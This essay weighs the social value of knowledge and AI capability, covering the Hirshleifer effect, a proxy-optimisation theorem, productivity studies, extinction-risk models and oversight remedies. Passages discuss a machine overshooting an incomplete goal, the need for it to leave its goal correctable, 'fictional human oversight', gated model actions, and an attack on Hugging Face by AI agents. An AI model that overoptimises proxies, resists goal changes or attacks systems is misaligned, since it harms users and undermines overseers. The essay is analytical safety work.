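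Suppose instead that an accurate forecast tells both farmers who will be lucky before they have agreed to anything. The lucky farmer then has no reason to share. Before the forecast arrives, each farmer has an even chance of 100 sacks, worth 10, or none, worth 0, for an average of 5. A certain harvest of 25 sacks would also be worth 5. On average, the forecast is therefore as bad for each of them as losing half their grain, even though the total harvest is unchanged.

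This is the *Hirshleifer effect*, named after the economist Jack Hirshleifer. *The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) starts with a milder case, in which identical people own corn and can trade it but not grow more. Next year each of them will have 200 units if the season is good and 80 if it is bad. If everyone learns which it will be, prices change, but nobody is better or worse off because they all end up with their own corn. But if one person learns it secretly, he can trade his claims to corn in the season that won't happen for claims to corn in the one that will. He then ends up with 333 units instead of 200 in a good season, or 200 instead of 80 in a bad one.

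Hirshleifer concluded that people can have strong reasons to spend money on forecasts that do nothing for society. A trading firm that pays for a better prediction system to beat its rivals by a second may be spending money this way. He added that public foreknowledge does have social value when people can change what they produce. If one crop suits a good season and another suits a bad one, people can use a forecast to choose which to sow.

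Similarly, if the forecast lets the unlucky farmer switch to a crop that yields at least about 17 sacks, both farmers are better off with the forecast than without it, even if they never share. They would do better still by agreeing to share before they read the forecast, because they could then use the warning without losing the insurance.

*The Two Faces of Information* analyses this trade-off for a whole economy. Public information helps people protect themselves against misfortune but makes it harder for them to insure one another, because nobody will insure against an outcome that everyone already knows. When insurance is the better protection, public information can be harmful even if it is free and precise. For example, a system that accurately predicted who would fall ill could help those people get early treatment, but insurers who saw the prediction could refuse to cover them. Whether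 the prediction does more good than harm depends partly on how much the treatment helps and partly on whether the law lets insurers use the prediction.

### Power that serves an incomplete goal

Power can also backfire when a machine carries out a request that leaves something out. A *proxy* is a measurable stand-in for what people want, such as clicks for satisfaction. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out what happens when a machine pursues a proxy as far as it can. They compare the problem to the myth of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and starved because his food did too.

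In their model, a person values several features of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one feature means less of another. The person can describe only some of these features to the machine. The machine's score depends only on the described features and rises with each of them. The machine keeps raising the score for as long as it can.

Their example is a system that recommends videos or articles. The designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the community's well-being, and they value the sum of the four. Users have limited attention, which the model represents by requiring the squares of the four amounts to add up to no more than 100. Revenue and engagement are easier to measure, so the designers tell the system to maximise those two. Here is how that might go with some made-up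 starting values:

| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Score the system maximises | What the designers value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best point | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the system does what the designers hoped, because revenue starts very low and giving up a little diversity raises it a lot. After the best point, each further gain in the score leaves the designers worse off. On the final stretch the score rises by only 0.14 while the value to them falls by nearly 1.9, so a weaker system that stopped halfway would have served them better.

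The loss in this example is limited because diversity and well-being can't fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that the loss can be unlimited if some omitted feature can fall far enough. Their proof also assumes, roughly, that pushing the world far enough in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns often make this true, since each additional unit of revenue then adds less to what people value or uses up more resources.

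The proof starts with any standard, however low. Under the technical condition, one of the possible worlds that meet the standard has the highest score. From that world, the machine can still raise the score by taking a little more from an omitted feature. A machine that keeps raising its score will therefore eventually exceed the highest score any acceptable world can have, which puts its world below the standard. This happens whichever features the person listed, as long as at least one is missing and can fall far enough.

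In this case, people's aims are good and the machine obeys, but the description of those aims is incomplete. Russell, by contrast, feared power in the hands of people with evil aims. Greater capability makes the outcome worse because the machine goes further past the point where the outcome is best.

The theorem has limits as a prediction. It shows that harm comes eventually but not how soon, and a real system may be switched off or replaced long before then. The model also keeps resources fixed, whereas new technology often adds to them. If the limit in the example rose from 100 to 200, revenue and engagement could reach 10 each. The designers would end up with 20, more than the 16 they started with, even though diversity and well-being had fallen to zero. The model also assumes that the machine can always gain by sacrificing what its objective leaves out. A real website that made its users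 miserable might lose them and the revenue they bring in.

### How to escape the result

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe ways to avoid the harm, one of which is to forbid the machine to change anything that isn't on its list. Every rise in the score is then a real gain. But it is hard to prevent changes to a large number of things that nobody has written down. The rule can also make the machine useless. In the table, the system starts with all its resources in use, so it couldn't improve anything without reducing diversity or well-being.

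Another is for the person to keep revising the goal. At regular intervals, she checks the state of the world and lists the features that currently matter most to her relative to the resources they use. At the start of the example, these are revenue and engagement. When all four features reach 5, which is the best point, they matter equally and she stops the system.

This works only if the machine doesn't waste resources. A wasteful machine might destroy most of the diversity for a tiny gain in revenue before she checked again, and the only sure protection against that is never to switch it on. The machine must also leave her free to change its goal, and it must not change the world too quickly for her to react. If the system in the table went from the first row to the third between two of her checks, she would see a total of 16 both times and might conclude that little had changed, although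 the system had already passed the best point.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also proved that revising the goal and protecting everything the goal leaves out can together lead to the best possible world. But their model assumes a person who sees the whole state of the world and knows how much she values each part of it, and they leave the limits of human reasoning to later work. Real people are less reliable. In the experiments on flattery, users gave higher ratings to chatbots that made them less willing to apologise. A person who used ratings like those to revise a machine's goal could introduce her own mistake while trying to correct the original one.

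## Have knowledge and capability brought greater social benefit?

Knowledge and technical power have helped make most people's lives longer and richer, but many of the gains came late, and some inventions did harm for decades before governments stopped them. The King Midas problem shows that greater power can backfire, but only experience can show how often. Experience with AI covers just a few years. Its users often produce much more, but researchers have found far less evidence that the extra output makes anyone better off.

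### Longer lives and higher incomes

Between 1970 and 2019, average world income per head rose from $5,760 to $16,552 in 2017 prices, and life expectancy rose from 56.1 to 72.8 years. Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, uses these figures to estimate the value of science. By 2019, the average person could expect to live about as long as an American in 1976. The Stanford economist Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, puts US income per head at about 18 times its 1870 level.

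Science produced only part of these gains. Better nutrition, sanitation and schooling for girls also saved many lives. Clancy attributes about 56 per cent of the rise in life expectancy to science, partly through medicine and partly through higher incomes. He also assumes that a year without science would reduce technological progress by a quarter. Both figures rest partly on his judgement. For example, about a quarter of patents directly cite a scientific article, but a citation doesn't prove that the invention needed the article.

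The benefits of discoveries spread slowly. Clancy estimates that a discovery takes about 20 years to become useful technology in the richest countries and another 54 to reach the average person in the world. An engineered virus could spread around the world in weeks or months.

### When wages fell behind

World averages don't show who gained or how long they had to wait. In *Engels' Pause* (2009), the economic historian Robert Allen compared wages with output during the British industrial revolution. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46 per cent, but wages rose by only 12 per cent after inflation. Most of the gain went to the owners of factories and other capital. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90 per cent and wages by 123 per cent. Over the whole 120 years, output per worker grew to about 2.8 times its starting level and wages to about 2.5 times theirs. Workers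 eventually received most of their share, but wages lagged for the first 60 years, which was longer than most people lived.

Allen thinks the delay was part of how growth worked. New machines made capital more valuable, profits rose, and owners reinvested them until there was enough capital for wages to rise too. In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson put more weight on choices and power. They argue that early machines mostly replaced skilled workers, such as handloom weavers, and that workers shared in the gains only after new industries had created new kinds of jobs and workers had gained influence through trade unions and the vote.

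The disagreement matters for anyone who expects the gains from AI to reach everybody eventually. If Allen is right, people in 1840 needed only to wait for the gains to spread, though that would have given a weaver little comfort. If Acemoglu and Johnson are right, the pause could have lasted much longer without political change. Investment, new industries and workers' rights all grew over the same decades, so their effects are hard to separate.

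### A century of leaded petrol

In 1921, engineers at General Motors found that a small amount of a lead compound stopped car engines from knocking, which let manufacturers build more powerful engines. The additive did what the engineers wanted, but their goal didn't account for how the exhaust would affect people.

Doctors already knew that lead was poisonous when several workers who made the lead additive for petrol died in 1924. The US Surgeon General held a conference the next year. A committee of experts then reported that it had found no good grounds for a ban, though it asked for more research. The companies that profited from leaded petrol paid for most of that research over the following decades.

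The research also lacked an unexposed group for comparison. Robert Kehoe, who led much of it, found lead in people who lived far from traffic and concluded that some lead in the body was natural and harmless. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that people everywhere had already absorbed lead from industry, so the amount Kehoe considered normal was far above the natural level.

The United States began to reduce the lead in petrol in the 1970s, partly because lead ruined the catalytic converters that new cars needed to meet pollution rules. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

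McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022) estimated in *Half of US Population Exposed to Adverse Lead Levels in Early Childhood* that lead had lowered the IQs of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, or about 2.6 points each. The estimate depends on how much a given amount of lead lowers IQ. Petrol was a major source of the lead, but some came from paint and pipes.

Parents could not notice a loss of 2.6 points in a child, and doctors could not trace it to a particular car, which helps explain why correction took so long. Haldane expected people to end injustices once science had magnified them until they were unbearable, but the harm from lead never became unbearable to any one person. AI could do similar harm if, for example, it made millions of people slightly worse at checking what they read.

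### From code to software that people use

A better AI model benefits people only if it helps them produce more and the additional output is worth having. Software is a good place to check both conditions because programmers adopted AI early and their work leaves detailed records.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active programmer from the same week a year earlier. The tools span three generations: programs that complete a line of code, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that finish a task by themselves. The table gives the combined effect of all three.

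| Stage of the work | Output with AI, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 times |

The gain shrinks at every stage, and Demirer and colleagues think this is because people still do much of the later work, including reviewing the code, fitting it together and deciding when it is ready. They estimate the *elasticity of substitution* between AI's output and this human work, a measure of how easily one can replace the other, at 0.25. At zero, extra code would be useless without extra human work.

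An elasticity of 0.25 is low enough to limit the gains severely. Suppose code and human work are equally important to a finished program. Let *C* be the amount of code and *H* the amount of human work, each set to 1 at the start. Output is then

(½·*C*⁻³ + ½·*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

If the amount of code doubles and the human work stays the same, output rises by 21 per cent. If AI could supply unlimited code, output would rise by only 26 per cent. For output to rise further, people would have to do more of the later work, or AI would have to take it over.

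A 30 per cent rise in releases is still a large gain, but it isn't clear that users have benefited from it. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app marketplaces. The number of new apps rose in most of them from mid-2025, but the total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any. A larger share of new apps failed to attract even a modest audience.

Even if total use stayed flat, people could benefit by switching to apps that suit them better, but the growing share of apps with hardly any users makes this less likely. The additional apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find the good ones, and the data can't show which. The marketplaces also leave out software that companies write for their own use, such as a program that saves a hospital's staff an hour a day.

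### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied software of this less visible kind. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a medium-sized company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by the pull requests each engineer completed per month. The company paid for as much AI as they wanted.

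By April 2026, active developers were submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. AI probably did not cause all of the increase. A study by He and colleagues compared each developer's work before and after adopting AI with that of coworkers in the same months, and its main estimate is that AI raised output by 46 per cent. Two other statistical methods gave smaller effects, one of which could be due to chance. Output rose by only about 12 per cent when developers started using AI, then grew further as they used it more.

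The number of pull requests is a proxy for productivity. The developers don't seem to have raised it the easiest way, by splitting the same work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and new features and repairs increased faster than routine maintenance. But He and colleagues could not measure whether the new features were useful, or whether the repairs fixed old faults or ones that AI had just introduced.

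The number of pull requests tripled, but the number of people reviewing them grew by only half. The share reviewed by any human fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share reviewed by an AI system rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share with written comments from human reviewers fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. Because the total had tripled, people still commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, but the number that went through without a written human comment roughly quadrupled.

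So far this has done no obvious damage. Developers did not undo a larger share of their changes, and they followed AI-written changes with repairs no more often than with new features. But these measures are rough and would miss undiscovered security flaws. AI systems also tend to make the same mistakes, so a second system may overlook the first one's errors.

Between July 2025 and April 2026, the company's monthly spending on Anthropic's coding tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer, and the cost per pull request rose more than tenfold. That is still much less than an engineer's salary, so the tool may well have been worth the money. But He and colleagues consider the company an unusually favourable case, and one with older code might gain less. In parts of the company's code from before 2022, the rise in output could have been due to chance.

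### Do programmers work faster?

In early 2025, METR tested how AI affected the speed of experienced programmers. The programmers chose tasks from their own projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent).

METR (2026) repeated the trial from August 2025 with newer tools. With AI, tasks took 18 per cent less time for ten programmers from the first trial and 4 per cent less for 47 new ones. Both results were compatible with no effect, but METR thinks the true gain was larger. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the programmers held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and others refused to take part, so the experiment lost many of the people and tasks that AI helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem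 worse.

The slowdown of early 2025 is therefore a poor guide to current tools. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes that newer models speed programmers up by a worthwhile amount, but that this kind of trial can no longer measure how much.

Surveys give much higher figures. In one that METR (2026) published in May, respondents typically thought AI had made them three times as fast but had multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2. They estimated in retrospect that it had already multiplied that value by 1.3 in March 2025, during the months when the first trial found a slowdown. Both results may be right, since the two groups and their work differed. But METR's own staff, who knew how badly programmers had misjudged their speed, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

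### Call centres, debates and discoveries

The evidence of a benefit is clearer in customer support than in software. *Machine Intelligence and Human Judgment* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) describes a study of call-centre workers in which AI raised the number of problems they solved per hour by 14 per cent on average. Novices and less skilled workers solved 34 per cent more, while the most experienced hardly gained. Callers want their problems solved, so this measure is much closer to a real benefit than lines of code are.

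AI can instead help skilled people most. In a university debating competition that Agrawal and colleagues also describe, AI made the better debaters 12 per cent more likely to win and did little for the weaker ones. They argue that AI replaces skill in predicting, such as guessing which answer will solve a customer's problem, but makes judgement more valuable, such as knowing which of ten arguments is worth using. If that is right, AI will narrow the gap between workers in some jobs and widen it in others. Where the gap widens, only people with good judgement would gain much, which slightly eases the concern that AI mainly helps careless people.

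AI seems to help individual scientists while narrowing what they study as a group. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined 41.3 million papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received almost five times as many citations, but the range of topics shrank by 4.6 per cent. AI may not have caused their success, since ambitious scientists may have been quicker to try it. The slightly narrower range could be good if researchers dropped the least promising topics, but it would be a loss if they dropped those with too little data for AI to work on.

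Strong claims about AI and discovery need particular care. Agrawal and colleagues had to remove a study on the subject from their article after the Massachusetts Institute of Technology said it had no confidence in the research and wanted it withdrawn.

### Why past success can't settle the question

Low wages and leaded petrol did great harm, but societies survived and eventually corrected them. A long record of such recoveries gives little reassurance about a technology that could end civilisation. People would not recover from the first such disaster, and, as with nuclear weapons, decades could well pass before it happened even if the yearly risk never fell.

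The record also covers only technologies people have already used. It can show that vaccines and electricity were worth having, but a new invention may carry a risk that none of the old ones did.

Economists can estimate the benefits from past experience, compare them with a forecast of the danger, and ask how much risk would be worth taking. The answer depends on how the danger changes over time and on how much people value additional income and longer lives.

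### Jones on growth and extinction

Jones imagines an AI that makes the economy grow by 10 per cent a year, five times the usual American rate, but has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone each year people use it. He made up these figures to illustrate the trade-off. How long should people keep the AI running?

He starts with the risks people accept for money, which imply that a year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000. That is about six times the $40,000 or so that an average American consumes in a year, so a 1 per cent risk of losing the year is as bad as losing 6 per cent of consumption. The AI adds 10 per cent to consumption, so it is worth using at first. If the risk were 2 per cent, the equivalent loss would be 12 per cent, and the AI would not be worth using at all.

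As people get richer, extra money matters less to them and staying alive matters more. They should stop the AI when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption to them, because the expected loss from a 1 per cent risk then equals the benefit of the growth. How soon they reach that point depends on how quickly extra income loses its value.

Suppose first that each doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being. The value of a year of life is then 6 + ln *c*, where *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's. It reaches 10 when *c* is about 55, after 40 years of growth. By then there is a 33 per cent chance that the AI has killed everyone, but in Jones's model the growth is worth the risk.

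If the danger and the growth rate stay the same but each doubling of consumption adds only half as much well-being as the one before, the value of a year of life becomes 7*c* − 1. It reaches 10 when consumption is just 57 per cent higher than today, so people should stop after four and a half years, with a 4 per cent chance of extinction.

Under the second assumption, rich and poor people would also disagree about the same AI. An average American should refuse it if the yearly risk is above about 1.7 per cent. For someone who consumes half as much, a year of life is worth only 2.5 years' consumption, so she should accept a risk of up to 4 per cent. But this assumes that her own income would grow by 10 per cent a year, and the experience of British workers in 1800 suggests that she can't count on that.

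### Longer lives change the answer

In a second version of the model, people face the danger only once, when they first switch on the AI. Without it, incomes grow by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year. With it, incomes grow by 10 per cent a year or become unlimited at once, and the death rate stays the same or halves. The table shows the highest risk of extinction that would be worth taking in each case.

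| Well-being added by each doubling of income | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Unlimited income | Unlimited income, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost as much as the last doubling | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| Half as much | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| A quarter as much | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

The middle row is the easiest to work out. A year of life at today's income is worth 6 units of well-being, and no income, however large, can make it worth more than 7. Jones also gives future years less weight than present ones, at a rate of 2 per cent a year that includes the chance of dying. If incomes grow at a rate *g*, the total well-being to come is

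7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + *g*)

The total is 325 without the AI and about 342 with it. A 4.9 per cent risk of losing everything would cancel that gain, so it is the highest risk people should accept. Even unlimited income would raise the total only to 350.

Halving the death rate lowers the discount rate from 0.02 to 0.015, because people are more likely to be alive to enjoy the later years. The total with 10 per cent growth rises to 458, and people could accept a 29 per cent risk and be no worse off on average. Extra money soon stops improving a life that is already comfortable, but an extra year of life is worth about as much as the year before.

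This result can easily mislead. A 29 per cent risk is the highest worth taking if the only alternative is never to use the AI. Jones recognises that people should accept only a much lower risk if they could make the AI safer by waiting ten years. The comparison also attributes longer lives entirely to AI, though medicine has long been extending them without it.

A more basic objection is that the model treats a 10 per cent chance of human extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population. Each person faces the same chance of dying in both cases. But in the second case the survivors can rebuild and have children, so many people would think the risk of extinction far worse.

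Giving the future more weight doesn't settle the matter either, because it can lower or raise the acceptable risk. With unlimited income and unchanged lifespans, it lowers the acceptable risk in the middle row from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent, because there is more to lose. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 91 per cent, because the model then counts the longer lives of a vast number of future people. Someone who cares a great deal about the future could therefore use the model to argue for extreme caution or extreme recklessness, depending on how much they expect AI to reduce the death rate.

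### Clancy on the returns to science

Clancy asks a similar question about science in general. He compares the world as it is with one in which all science stops for a year. The pause would leave people with somewhat lower incomes and worse health, but it would also delay what he calls the *time of perils*, when small groups will be able to engineer deadly viruses.

He explains the trade-off through a parent who cares about a child and a future grandchild. Another year of science exposes the child to one more year of danger. If the child dies, the grandchild is never born, so a yearly risk *d* means an expected loss of 2*d* lifetimes. That year of science also improves the grandchild's life by about 0.125 per cent through higher income and 0.26 per cent through better health. The gains and losses are equal when *d* is about 0.19 per cent.

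In Clancy's two full models, which cover the whole world and many generations, science does more good than harm as long as additional deaths each year stay below a break-even point, which is 0.15 per cent of the population in one model and 0.13 per cent in the other. At today's population, even the lower figure means more than ten million additional deaths every year.

Clancy bases his estimates of the actual danger on a forecasting tournament with 170 participants. About half were experts in particular risks and half were *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The experts' answers imply an additional yearly risk of death of about 0.04 per cent, and the superforecasters' about 0.002 per cent. Both are well below the break-even point. Clancy's preferred estimate is that a dollar spent on science does about 60 times as much good as a dollar given to someone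 who earns $50,000 a year.

The possibility of extinction makes the result much less secure. In Clancy's more realistic model, using the superforecasters' figures, the net benefit of a year of science is about 11 days of well-being for everyone now alive. The superforecasters put the yearly risk of extinction during the time of perils at 1 in 625,000. That risk outweighs the benefit of a year of science if the long-run future is worth more than about 19,000 years of the world's present well-being (11 days × 625,000).

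The experts thought extinction was about 140 times as likely, at 1 in 4,375 a year. With their figures, a pause is better if the future is worth more than about 95 years of present well-being. Most people who expect civilisation to last at all would value the future more highly than that. In Clancy's simpler model, which assumes larger health gains, the two thresholds rise to about 91,000 and 470 years.

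Clancy thinks the superforecasters are probably right. Forecasters who were better at predicting other people's answers tended to estimate lower risks of extinction, which suggests that they understood the opposing arguments. People who worried more about AI also gave higher probabilities for disasters such as asteroid impacts, which looks like general pessimism. In an earlier study, experts' central estimates added up to 2.75 biological attacks between 2013 and 2022, when there was apparently only one. This last point is weak, because even if 2.75 had been the correct average, there would have been about a 24 per cent chance of one attack or none.

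He gives the superforecasters a 3 in 4 chance of being right. If they are wrong, he sees an even chance that the dangerous discoveries have already been made, so a pause would come too late. If they haven't, he sees another even chance that faster science would bring protection sooner. That leaves a chance of about 6 per cent that faster science isn't worth the risk of extinction. He concludes that faster science is very probably good for the world, and that people should work on reducing the dangers separately.

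But a 6 per cent chance of being wrong can outweigh the other 94 per cent if the loss is large enough. Multiplying that 6 per cent by the experts' estimate of extinction risk gives a risk of about 1 in 70,000 for each year of science. The future would need to be worth only about 2,000 years of present well-being to justify a pause. This calculation leaves out cases in which faster science makes extinction less likely, and including them could reverse the result. Clancy sees the problem but declines to do the calculation because he distrusts models that go so far beyond experience.

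His estimates also leave out the dangers of AI, except where it helps people make biological weapons. He chose biology because universities still make most of its basic discoveries, whereas a few companies largely determine the pace of AI. An argument for spending more on public science therefore doesn't support letting those companies move faster.

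## What keeps the errors from compounding?

Jones and Clancy weigh the benefits of progress against dangers they mostly take as given, but people can also reduce those dangers. They can check AI's work better, build AI that refuses to help with abuse, slow AI development, put protective discoveries ahead of dangerous ones, or improve their own judgement. Each remedy addresses a different step of the compounding argument.

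### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Better checking is meant to stop people from passing on or enlarging the machine's errors. For example, the housing officer could read the inspector's report and write down her own decision before opening the summary. Researchers call a design that requires this a *cognitive forcing function* because it makes people think before they can accept an answer.

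*To Trust or to Think* (2021) compared three forcing designs with two that only explained the AI's advice. According to *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024), the forcing designs reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but people gave the most effective designs the lowest ratings. A company that chose its software by user ratings would therefore tend to reject those designs.

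A 2026 trial by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared doctors who saw an AI's analysis before giving their own answers with doctors who answered first. The seventy American doctors worked through written cases with a version of GPT-4 that had special instructions for working with doctors. After both analyses were done, the AI listed where they agreed and disagreed, and criticised each diagnosis.

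Doctors who saw the AI's analysis before answering scored 85 per cent. Those who answered first scored 75 per cent on their own and 82 per cent after seeing the analysis, though some of that improvement may have come from taking a second look. The 3-point gap between the two groups' final scores could be due to chance (confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). On final diagnoses and next steps, the doctors who saw the AI's analysis first did 8.9 points better, and that gap is less likely to be due to chance.

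Committing first is meant to protect people when the AI is wrong, but this trial was a weak test of that. The AI scored 87 per cent on its own, so following it was usually a good idea, and the researchers had not planted any errors in its advice. The results therefore don't show that committing first is useless.

The trial also revealed a problem with the method. Everett and colleagues checked a sample of 58 cases to see how often the AI's supposedly independent list contained all three of the doctor's first diagnoses. It did so in 3 per cent of cases when the AI went first and in 48 per cent when the doctor had already given it her answers. A doctor who commits first may therefore mistake a repetition of her own opinion for confirmation. To avoid this, the system would have to produce its analysis without seeing hers.

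### Explanations, warnings and sources

*Is That Clear?* (2026), summarising earlier research, reports that an AI system's explanations of its reasoning can lead people to accept its recommendations whether they are right or wrong, without making the person and the system more accurate together. This is contrary to many people's expectation that explanations make a system easier to check.

In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, doctors diagnosed rare blood diseases, tried again after seeing a model's answer, and tried a third time after seeing its reasoning. When the model's answer was biased, the doctors' answers often stayed the same or got worse, and seeing the reasoning did not reduce this effect. The estimated odds ratio was 46 before they saw the reasoning and 54 afterwards. The first estimate's confidence interval runs from about 6 to nearly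 6,000, so the biased answers clearly mattered, but we can't tell how much.

The way an AI explains its answer may affect whether people catch its errors. In *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* (Spitzer et al., 2026), radiologists did best when the AI gave step-by-step reasoning. Lists of possible diagnoses, a format they knew well, made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions. Radiologists can check each step against the scan, whereas a list may only give them more diagnoses to choose from.

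Showing uncertainty can reduce errors or add to them. *Is That Clear?* reports that people rely less on a model's answers when it expresses doubt in the first person, as in "I'm not sure, but". Relying less helps only when the answer is wrong. The deferring officer, whose software was wrong 5 per cent of the time, let through 60 per cent of its errors and reversed 2 per cent of its right recommendations, for a final error rate of 4.9 per cent. If constant warnings cut the share of errors let through to 40 per cent but doubled the share of right recommendations reversed to 4 per cent, the final error rate would rise to 5.8 per cent (2.0 + 3.8).

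Warnings are more useful if they appear mainly when the machine is wrong. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested this with 72 doctors trained in AI. They worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the researchers had planted serious errors in the advice for three of them. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's overall accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light showing the average rating that three models from different families had given the recommendation. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

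That is a useful gain, but the trial probably makes the traffic light look more reliable than it would be in a hospital. The researchers invented the errors, so the other models had no particular reason to make them too. When errors arise naturally, models often make the same ones, and the light could then turn green for a wrong diagnosis. The doctors also received both parts of the warning together, so we can't tell from the trial which part helped.

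A source that doesn't depend on any model avoids this problem. Gjergji and Enkelejda Kasneci recommend in *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* that systems show the exact passages behind each claim, with their dates, and display conflicting sources instead of merging them. They use the term *uncertainty laundering* for turning a weakly supported answer into a polished document that no longer shows any doubt. The analyst who reported on the Chinese ship did this with AI's help. Dates would have helped in the Minab case if someone had had time to look at them.

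All these checks take time. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who answered first took about a minute longer per case, though that could be chance. The housing officer would have to read 180 pages to answer first. A council would have to reserve such checks for decisions that are expensive or hard to undo.

### Asking whether mistakes can still be corrected

The Kasnecis also propose that reviewers ask in every safety review whether the AI system improves or weakens the institution's ability to correct errors, before they count faster work as progress. This includes whether staff can trace a decision to its sources, whether the people affected can challenge it, whether an expert can overrule it, and whether anyone learns from near misses.

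The share of old errors that staff correct each year can matter more than the software's accuracy. In the earlier example of the housing records, there were ten new false entries a year, staff corrected half of the old ones, and the number of false entries settled at 20. Suppose better software makes only five new errors a year, but the council cuts its staff and those who remain correct only a tenth of the old errors. The number of false entries then settles at 50, even though the software makes half as many errors as before.

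The Kasnecis suggest measuring how long a human reviewer spends on each case, how many planted errors she finds and how often she overrules the machine. They call it *fictional human oversight* when someone formally approves decisions but lacks the time, evidence or authority to refuse. A high approval rate doesn't prove that oversight is fictional, since the software may usually be right. Planted errors distinguish the two possibilities better than review times do, because a bored reviewer can leave a page open without reading it.

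They also want to let a model propose any action but have a separate system decide whether to allow it. That system would approve low-risk actions automatically and require independent verification for high-risk ones. The officer's software could then draft twelve approvals but not issue them.

Their article is a perspective piece that draws on other people's research and does not test the proposal. The proposal's main cost is spare capacity, because an organisation has to keep paying experts who seldom find anything wrong. A rival that dismisses its experts looks cheaper until something goes badly wrong.

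### AI that refuses to help

An AI system that refuses to help people with bad purposes directly denies them leverage. Köbis and colleagues found that human agents often disobeyed requests to cheat, while machines rarely did. AI that refused such requests could restore part of the many-hands check.

Anthropic published a constitution for Claude in January 2026. Amodei describes it as a set of values and principles that the model keeps in mind during its training tasks (SiliconANGLE, 2026). One of its instructions is that Claude should not help any person or small group seize extreme and illegitimate power, even if Anthropic asks. The document compares such a refusal to that of a soldier or official whose cooperation a plot would once have needed. The constitution covers Anthropic's general models, but some of the company's specialised models don't fully fit it.

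Writing down a principle doesn't ensure that a model will follow it. A convincing test would put current models into realistic plots, including plots by their own maker, and count how often they refused.

A model would have to refuse very reliably to protect against a plot as well as the people it replaces. In the earlier example, AI replaced 90 people who each had a 5 per cent chance of refusing, so the chance that all 90 would have agreed was about 1 per cent. Copies of one model that all decide alike would have to refuse 99 per cent of the time to give the same protection. A plotter can also reword a refused request and try again. If each attempt has an independent 10 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is 88 per cent. Asking 20 officials to join a coup would be far riskier for him, because one of them might report him.

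The main objection is that refusal moves trust from people to the machine and its maker. The maker decides what counts as abuse, and it may be mistaken or have interests of its own. A council leader could get help with his evictions by describing them as a safety clearance. An officer who needed to empty a burning tower block at midnight might be refused because the request looked like an illegal mass eviction. A company could also publish strict rules for its customers and secretly exempt itself.

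The objection is weaker against a system that only refuses than against one that alerts the police or sabotages a plan. A refusal leaves people free to do the work themselves, as they did before AI. But this becomes less true as organisations dismiss the people who know how to do the work. If nobody else could send the letters, the model's refusal would amount to a veto. A council that wants to rely on an AI that can refuse should therefore keep some staff who can act without it. Outsiders should also be able to test whether the model treats its maker's requests as it treats everyone else's.

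### Slowing development

Slower development could give judgement and institutions time to keep up with AI's capabilities. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The statement asks the US government to support an international effort to create the means to slow AI development, though it doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet. An international effort is needed because competition discourages any company or country from slowing alone.

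Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), calling on companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. He was convinced by AI's growing role in building its successors and by an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his view that researchers can still learn a great deal from existing models, so even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

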